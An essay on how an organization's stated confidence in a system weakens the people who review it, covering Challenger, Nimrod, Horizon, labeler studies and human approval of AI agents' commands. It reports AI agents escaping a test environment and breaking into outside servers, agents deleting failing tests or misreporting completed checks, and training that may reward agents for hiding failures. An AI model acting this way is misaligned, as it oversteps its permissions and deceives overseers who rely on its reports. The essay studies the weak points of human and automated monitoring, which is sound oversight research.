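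Subtle faults make the loop much worse. With a d′ of 1.5, monitors who treat misses and false alarms as equally bad find 56 faults in the first round, about two in the second and none in the third. Management would then announce a fault rate of zero for an agent that still goes wrong in one transcript out of 20. If monitors instead treat a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm, they catch 71% of faults and the announced rate settles at about 3.5%.

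A similar loop can work through reading time. In the earlier example based on Lijo's search model, monitors who start with the true fault rate of 5% catch 80% of the faults. Repeated announcements lower that share to 72%, at which point the announced rate is 3.6%. If the company starts by claiming the break-even rate of 1% or less, the monitors in the model read nothing, so they have no experience that could correct the claim.

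### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail what the operator and the company could have learned before the crash.

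Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Even 73 perfect loops would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about one loop in 25. Successful trips could also hide the fact that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and most of these encounters had presumably ended without harm.

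Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Anyone who looked at that history might reasonably have worried more about other drivers than about the software. Nineteen minutes before the collision, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging. The operator took control within three seconds and soon switched the system back on. That failure came with a warning and was easy to handle, but when the car failed to recognize the pedestrian, it sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

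The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On the first loop, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. On the second loop, the operator looked down for about five seconds, then up one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

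Investigators called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but watching a show at the wheel was also a deliberate breach of company rules, and one case isn't enough to separate the effect of trust in the car from that of boredom.

Uber had removed safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive operator. Its engineers had set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, so the two systems would not interfere with each other. That braking prevented a collision in 17 of the 20 variations of the crash that Volvo simulated. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019).

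Uber said it went from two operators per car to one because a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking simple enough for one operator to do both jobs, and because smaller crews let it run more cars. Operators could have inferred that the company trusted the software, but the investigation does not establish that they did. The change did remove a colleague who could have seen both the pedestrian and the driver's phone. The NTSB also described the second person as a reminder to the driver of what the job required.

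A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. These checks still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. The operator had a clean disciplinary record and had received a reward for overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. The operator had looked reliable because the lapses went unseen, just as an agent looks safe when reviewers miss its faults.

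When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Before this, operators and supervisors had seldom learned of lapses that did not end in a crash.

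## What happens to a warning after a reviewer raises it

Noticing a fault prevents harm only if the reviewer reports it and someone with authority over the system acts on the report. The examples so far treated noticing and reporting as a single step, but a monitor may notice that a coding agent deleted a test, decide it is probably harmless, and not report it.

Suppose monitors notice 80% of faults and report 60% of the ones they notice, and escalation staff act on 50% of the reports. Then 24% of faults lead to action (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24). In a queue with 500 faulty transcripts, monitors notice 400 and report 240, and escalation staff act on 120. The table shows how this number changes when the steps improve or get worse.

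| Situation | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Acted on, if reported | Faults that lead to action (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 60% | 50% | 120 |
| Monitors notice everything | 100% | 60% | 50% | 150 |
| Escalation staff act on every report | 80% | 60% | 100% | 240 |
| Every step is a fifth weaker | 64% | 48% | 40% | 61 |

A company that announces its agent is safe should worry about roughly the situation in the last row, because the claim can weaken all three steps. Monitors may read less carefully or want more evidence before they consider something a fault. Those who notice something odd have a reason to doubt themselves, and reporting it would contradict their managers. Escalation staff have usually heard the same claim and may work for the person who made it. No single step gets drastically worse, but the number of faults that lead to action falls by almost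 half.

Adding reviewers helps less when all their warnings go to the same manager. Suppose five reviewers each come across the same kind of fault. If their warnings went through separate reporting chains, the chance that at least one led to action would be 75%. If they all went to one manager, who either accepted that the problem was real or didn't, the chance would be 48%. At least one reviewer would almost certainly report the fault, so whether anyone acted on it would depend on the manager.

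People can fail to notice a problem even when they know the machine makes mistakes. In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of them. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

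The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Yet when its instructions contradicted the gauges, they followed them about two-thirds of the time. Overall, they still responded correctly to more events than the students without an aid, 89 compared with 84.

### Answering to someone whose view is known

After a missed warning, organizations often try to make people more accountable, which in psychology means that people expect to justify their decisions to someone. Whether this makes them more careful depends a good deal on whether they know what that person thinks.

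Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition fees. They promised some participants anonymity. They told the rest to expect a recorded conversation in which they would justify their opinions to another participant, whom they described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. About half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, with these results:

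| Expected audience | Average opinion (7 = most liberal) | Complexity of written thoughts (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 |

People shifted their positions toward those of the audience they expected. When they didn't know the audience's views, their positions stayed roughly the same, but they thought about the issues in a more complex way. Complexity was scored by how well people recognized several sides of an issue and connected them. A statement that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1, and one that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. Even the group with the most complex thinking scored, on average, only a little above the level of a one-sided statement.

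The other participants rated the policies before writing anything. Those who expected an audience also knew whom they would face, but their opinions did not shift significantly. They then wrote simpler thoughts than participants who expected no audience, apparently because they were defending a position they had already taken. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to adopt the audience's view almost automatically, but they concluded that the shift came largely from thinking about the issue from the other person's perspective, which takes time.

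If monitors react in the same way, a monitor who knows that the manager trusts the agent may think over a borderline transcript and sincerely conclude that it is acceptable. A promise of confidentiality would not reveal this error, because the monitor would not be hiding anything.

The comparison is imperfect because a transcript with a deleted test is harder to explain away than an opinion about tuition fees, and more complex thinking is not necessarily more accurate. But the audience in the experiment was a stranger with no power over the participants, and a manager who decides on promotions probably influences reviewers more.

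In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically mainly when they learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about how people reached a decision rather than what they decided. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people usually know their audience outside the laboratory. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) draws on the same review to caution that accountability is "no panacea" for failures such as the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

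Experienced professionals also take their audience into account. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

### Accountability among people who supervise machines

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid and varied what they were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

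In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on how they performed in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps professional pilots already hold themselves to a standard that an experimenter can't easily raise. If so, accountability would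 help a newly hired labeler more than an experienced monitor.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: how much the players shared, their own score and the partner's score. These measures are closely related, so they are hardly three separate findings. The game also did not involve looking for faults.

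In the student experiments where accountability helped, the researchers wanted accurate answers and knew which answers were accurate. A company that has announced that its agent is safe may not want accuracy in the same way. Its managers also usually don't know which transcripts are faulty, so they can check whether a monitor's verdicts agree with the official fault rate but not whether they are correct. If the monitor has to justify every flag but never has to justify passing a transcript, the monitor is accountable mainly for disagreeing with the company.

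### Who has to prove what

An organization can require proof that a system is safe before releasing it, or release it unless someone proves that it is unsafe. This choice can decide the outcome, but only when the evidence is mixed, as it usually is when a warning first arrives.

Suppose a company's policy is to release an agent only if the chance of a serious undiscovered fault is below 5%. The manager thinks the chance is 1%. A monitor then reports something that is ten times as likely to turn up with a serious fault as without one. The odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or a chance of about 9%, so the policy requires the company to stop and investigate.

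Suppose instead that the company expects the monitor to prove with 95% certainty that the agent has a serious fault. A 9% chance is far too low. Even a manager who initially thought the chance was 50% would reach only 91% after the report, and the release would go ahead.

Confident statements about an agent's safety can weaken a warning in two ways. They lower managers' initial estimate of the chance that something is wrong, and they can shift the burden of proof without anyone deciding to. Once a company has told its customers and staff that the agent is safe, it can go ahead without further argument, and whoever wants a delay has to justify it. That person is often a junior employee who lacks the time, data or authority to run the tests that would settle the matter.

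### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, published its report that June.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote an appendix about how reliable people at NASA believed the shuttle to be. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

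The shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement. NASA had flown 24 safe missions in a row before Challenger, and the chance of that was 79% even if the engineers were right. But a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but nothing in that history made 1 in 100,000 believable. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

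Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, were already worried about the O-rings. Six months before the Challenger launch, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that the joint they sealed could cause a loss of life. On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, the engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers on the conference call objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

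Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice before a flight. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had at first recommended against launching, or that its engineers still objected.

The engineers' case that evening was weaker than it could have been. They had seen O-ring damage after the coldest flight, but also after a warm one, and their comparison left out the flights without damage. The pattern was much clearer when the commission included every flight. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If NASA had required proof that a cold launch was safe, the people who wanted to launch would have had to do this analysis. Instead, the engineers had a few hours to make a case against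 launching.

### A safety case for an aircraft that seemed safe

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe.

On paper, the Ministry of Defence put the burden of proof in the right place by requiring a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, worked on the Nimrod's safety case with a ministry team between 2001 and 2005, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

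Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left open about 40% of the hazards it had identified and left another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team did not check the work properly, and neither did QinetiQ before approving it.

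No group of engineers argued against flying the Nimrod, as Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching Challenger. The evidence that the Nimrod was unsafe was in the unfinished hazard list, which included the compartment where the fire probably started, and in the fleet's maintenance history. A hot-air pipe had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a wake-up call. The Challenger warning failed when managers declined to act on it, while the Nimrod warning mostly failed because nobody put the evidence together. A rule that demands proof of safety achieves little if the people who have to supply the proof already assume the system is safe.

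Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would make it harder to treat safety as the expected conclusion. But a team that believed its aircraft was safe could presumably fill in a risk case just as carelessly.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, and insisted for years that Horizon was robust.

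The Court of Appeal overturned 39 of the convictions in 2021. It found that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that no money was missing. To show this, sub-postmasters would have needed detailed system data that they couldn't see.

Contrary evidence came from several sources. Sub-postmasters reported unexplained shortfalls, and many later said the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. Fujitsu's support staff kept records of known errors. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported defects that had affected 76 branches. The firm also said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and the Post Office emphasized this publicly. The Post Office ended the firm's work in 2015.

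An internal Post Office report from 2010 is an unusually clear example of writing for readers whose view is already known. In it, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, set out reasons to have confidence in the Horizon software. He later told the public inquiry that the managing director had asked him for those reasons. He also advised against an independent investigation, on the grounds that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and that a sign of doubt about its own system could halt its prosecutions. By then, the Post Office's cases against its own sub-postmasters depended on confidence in Horizon.

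The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with compensation and the harm people suffered, including a real possibility that 13 people took their own lives as a result. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

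Of the three cases, this one is the most like the review of an AI system. Horizon's errors were intermittent and looked the same on screen as correct figures. The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on the people best placed to notice the errors, so reporting a problem could mean reporting themselves. Because callers were told they were the only ones having problems, others could not see the pattern in hundreds of separate warnings.

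### Disasters and hindsight

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries give a biased sample of how organizations treat warnings. Suppose an organization receives 1,000 serious warnings, of which 20 are correct. Its managers act on 100, including ten of the correct ones, and overrule the other 900. Inquiries will examine the ten correct warnings that the managers overruled, and each will find that someone had known about the problem and that management hadn't listened. None will examine the 890 warnings that the managers rightly overruled. Yet the managers did much better than chance, since a warning they acted on was nine times as likely to be correct as one they overruled.

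Investigators also know the outcome, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that this knowledge makes people overestimate how predictable an event was. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger records in detail, argued in 1996 that NASA's engineers and managers had followed the normal procedures for years, and that each flight that returned with damaged O-rings made the damage seem more acceptable. In her account, the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

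The hindsight objection applies less to Boisjoly's memo, the Nimrod's list of open hazards and Ismay's report, because all three date from before anyone knew the outcome. The figure of 1 in 100,000 was also implausible before Challenger was lost, given the record of earlier rockets. Hindsight is an even weaker explanation for Horizon, because the Post Office faced similar complaints from many branches for more than a decade.

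The inquiries are therefore good evidence that an organization's confidence can stop a warning, and they describe in detail how this happens, but they are poor evidence of how often. They also can't separate the effect of confidence from that of other pressures. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, the Nimrod team was working during years of budget cuts and reorganization, and the Post Office had its reputation and its prosecutions to protect.

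### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI is about the consequences employees face for raising concerns. In July 2026, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in.

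OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, and that the company had given her this access for recruiting. Later reports, including Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers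 Over Signal Chats* (2026), said OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny.

The researchers also wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. No published figures show whether OpenAI's staff now report fewer concerns.

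An earlier warning at the company may have failed at the last of the three steps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter that 20 Democratic House members sent to OpenAI on 29 October. The letter, citing the New York Times, says two employees told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would delay the models' release.

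## Labelers, transcript reviewers and people who approve AI agents' actions

No published study appears to have given groups of professional reviewers different accounts of an AI model's safety and then counted the known faults each group caught. Lijo came close by varying the fault rate stated in a reviewer's instructions, but that reviewer was an AI model. Researchers and companies have measured how well people check AI systems when everyone is told the same thing. In three of these studies, people caught about 14%, 38% and 54% of the faults.

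### How a company's opinion reaches its labelers

Labelers can infer how good a company thinks its model is from how it sets up their work, even if it never tells them. If the guidelines ask them to "fix any mistakes" in an answer, they will probably expect few mistakes. If a model has already filled in each label, accepting it takes one click and correcting it takes several, so labelers can guess that the company expects them to accept more labels than they correct. A confident suggestion can also reduce reviewers' effort, as Agarwal and colleagues found with their online fact-checkers.

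Pay per item has a similar effect. A labeler who earns 20 cents an item makes $24 an hour by accepting each suggestion after 30 seconds, and $8 an hour by checking each one for 90 seconds. The company may have set that rate on the assumption that most suggestions are right, and a labeler who doubts this earns less by checking.

An answer key can penalize disagreement more directly. Companies score their labelers against keys, which are sets of items with supposedly known labels. If a model produced the key and nobody checked it carefully, a labeler who correctly disagrees with the model loses points and may learn to agree.

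Labelers also have their own opinions of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how people evaluate AI-generated suggestions. People's attitudes towards AI predicted the errors they missed better than any demographic characteristic did, and sceptics caught more errors. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, people with more trusting attitudes caught more of the automation's failures. The 2025 study compared people who already had different attitudes, so it doesn't show that a company could improve its labelers' work by making them more sceptical.

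### Teachers who corrected a colleague's grade or an AI's

Telling people that a label came from an AI does not always make them defer to it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one correct, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers read that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade.

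When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.59 points, compared with 1.39 points for teachers who thought it came from a colleague. The averages differ by 14%, while the effect of the AI label estimated by regression was 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

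A labeler who checks an AI grader's verdicts on chatbot answers could miss ones that are too harsh or too lenient. Missing a harsh verdict wastes good training data, because a good answer is counted as faulty. It is usually worse to miss a lenient one and count a faulty answer as good. Among teachers, the AI label did no measurable harm in the lenient case, but that pattern might not carry over to labelers, because teachers may expect a machine to be a strict grader for reasons that don't apply to chatbots.

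On average, the teachers rated the AI well below the human colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, yet they left more of its harsh grade in place. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to how capable and responsible teachers thought the AI was. That explanation is uncertain because teachers gave these ratings after they had graded the work and may have been justifying their grading.

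Any proposed grade strongly influenced the teachers, whoever it came from. A list told them which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade in seconds. Yet even with a colleague's harsh grade, the average gap was nearly half of the original three-point error. The stakes were low, since there was no real student and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The experiment varied only who had proposed the grade, and nobody told the teachers that the AI was accurate, as an employer might tell its labelers.

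### What a labeler's misses do to training and test scores

A company can train a model to produce more of the outputs that labelers marked as good and avoid those they marked as faulty. Missing faults at random weakens the training signal, but if labelers keep missing the same kind of fault, the model learns that this kind is acceptable.

Suppose labelers grade 10,000 outputs with 400 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones. They catch 90% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones. Assume for simplicity that training removes the same share of each kind as the labelers caught.

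| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | True fault rate | Rate the labelers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 100 | 5% | 3.8% |
| After training | 40 | 80 | 1.2% | 0.52% |

The new model is better, with about a quarter as many faults. But the labelers now find only about a seventh as many as before, so the improvement looks larger than it is. Their overall catch rate falls from 76% to 43%, even though they work in exactly the same way, because two thirds of the remaining faults are subtle. If the company announces a fault rate of 0.52%, it understates the true rate by more than half.

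Errors that labelers miss can also distort the tests that companies use to compare models. Suppose a company builds an answer key for 1,000 questions by having its own model answer them and labelers correct the mistakes. The model gets 100 wrong, and the labelers correct 60 of those. The other 40 wrong answers stay in the key, so the model scores 94% when its true accuracy is 90%. A rival that gets 950 questions right, including those 40, scores 91% because the key marks its answers to those 40 as wrong. The worse model ranks first, and the company can truthfully tell its reviewers that its model outscored the rival on the test.

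### Checking a model that is right most of the time

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on subjects they knew little about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and could change their answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked the model directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

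Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. If they had accepted the model's original answers, they would have got 75% right.

The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, which are the most informative ones. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, or 38%. But in 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12, the participant had clicked the wrong option, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the 192, people reached the right answer by catching the model in a contradiction or piecing together what it had told them.

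Deferring to the model was reasonable, because it was right more often than the reviewers were. But a reviewer who defers for that reason provides no check on the model, and this problem gets worse as models improve. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging study in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Those participants probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy helps less as models become able to answer more of the questions their reviewers can.

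Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the other half when the model's original answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. The chance to earn a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, people checked longer answers from a stronger model, GPT-4, by researching them online. This made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Everyone in both experiments knew that the model was usually right, so neither experiment shows how much that knowledge contributed to the results. People told that the same model was wrong about a quarter of the time might have checked its answers more critically.

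### A clearer display with the same catch rate

People who monitor AI agents have to check a long series of actions as well as the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web and shows the user a record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

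In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the designs, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and the flowchart made the plan easier to see than the execution.

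In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and compared this new display with the old one. Each participant judged four finished tasks with each display, half of which were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
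| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because participants rejected two fewer right answers. They caught 54% of errors with both displays. With the new display, they found errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed an error. With so few participants, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

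The checklist may have caused the extra confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had checked a price. A company that adds such ticks to its review software is claiming that every item is safe, even if its managers say nothing about the agent.

### People who approve an agent's commands

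Some reviewers have to decide before the agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 200 is dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly will approve 99.5% of them. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

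The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all requests, and someone who refused at that rate without reading would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. After 50 or more requests, the testers did little better than this, though they were not the same people as Claude Code's users.

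People may be more careful in their own work than the testers were, because the testers used an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change called "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most permission requests. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, had already said that its employees' review of commands appeared to be weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. The report said this was likely because nearly all such reviews find nothing malicious, so people become less cautious.

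Users examine plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many of these rejections probably reflect preferences rather than concerns about danger, but they show that people will disagree with the agent when they have something substantial to judge. A command in the middle of a task gives them less to judge and interrupts them more.

The experiment with the testers did not vary what they heard about the agent. If Anthropic had told half of them that another system had already screened the commands, the experiment was large enough to have a better than 85% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 14% to 8%.

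Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Users can reasonably take this as a sign that Anthropic considers it safe, though the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic's earlier article was more reserved about the automated check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, though the results with the testers suggest that few people do this.

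An automated check also changes how often a human reviewer sees a fault. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, 50 of them dangerous. If the check blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the harmless ones (the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' ordinary use), it blocks about 44 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. About half of the blocked commands would be dangerous, so for a person who reviewed only those, dangerous commands would no longer be rare enough to cause inattention. But nobody would review the five or six dangerous commands the check missed.

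*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent that works for hours. It recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. This works only if the evidence of reliability doesn't come from the approvals. Otherwise an agent could be given more freedom because its approvers had stopped reading what they approved.

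### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", even when nobody exaggerates how safe the agent is.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone who uses an agent wants the task finished, but is also supposed to stop the agent when it goes wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than the user can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts. They cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent that deletes a failing test would get past both shortcuts.

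They argue that people who let an agent do the work for months also lose the skills they need to judge it, and that beginners may never acquire them. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The better a machine performs, the less practice its operators get, although they are still expected to take over when it fails.

Developers often train agents using people's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make later users' reviews even more superficial. It could also reward agents for hiding failures that users are unlikely to notice. The agent's output would then reassure users even without management's stated confidence.

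Some parts of this argument have much more evidence than others. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the claim that attention fades during a session, but it isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill, since the testers might recover completely after a night's sleep. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on developers' accounts of their own experience and on research into other uses of AI and automation, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The training loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

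They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. The green ticks in the Magentic-UI study may be an example. A third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that much of the training meant to align models depends on ratings from the same tired people.

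The reply to the first objection is the weakest. Even if approvers don't learn to follow every step of an agent's work, they could learn which steps deserve attention. Nobody has yet studied them for long enough to find out.

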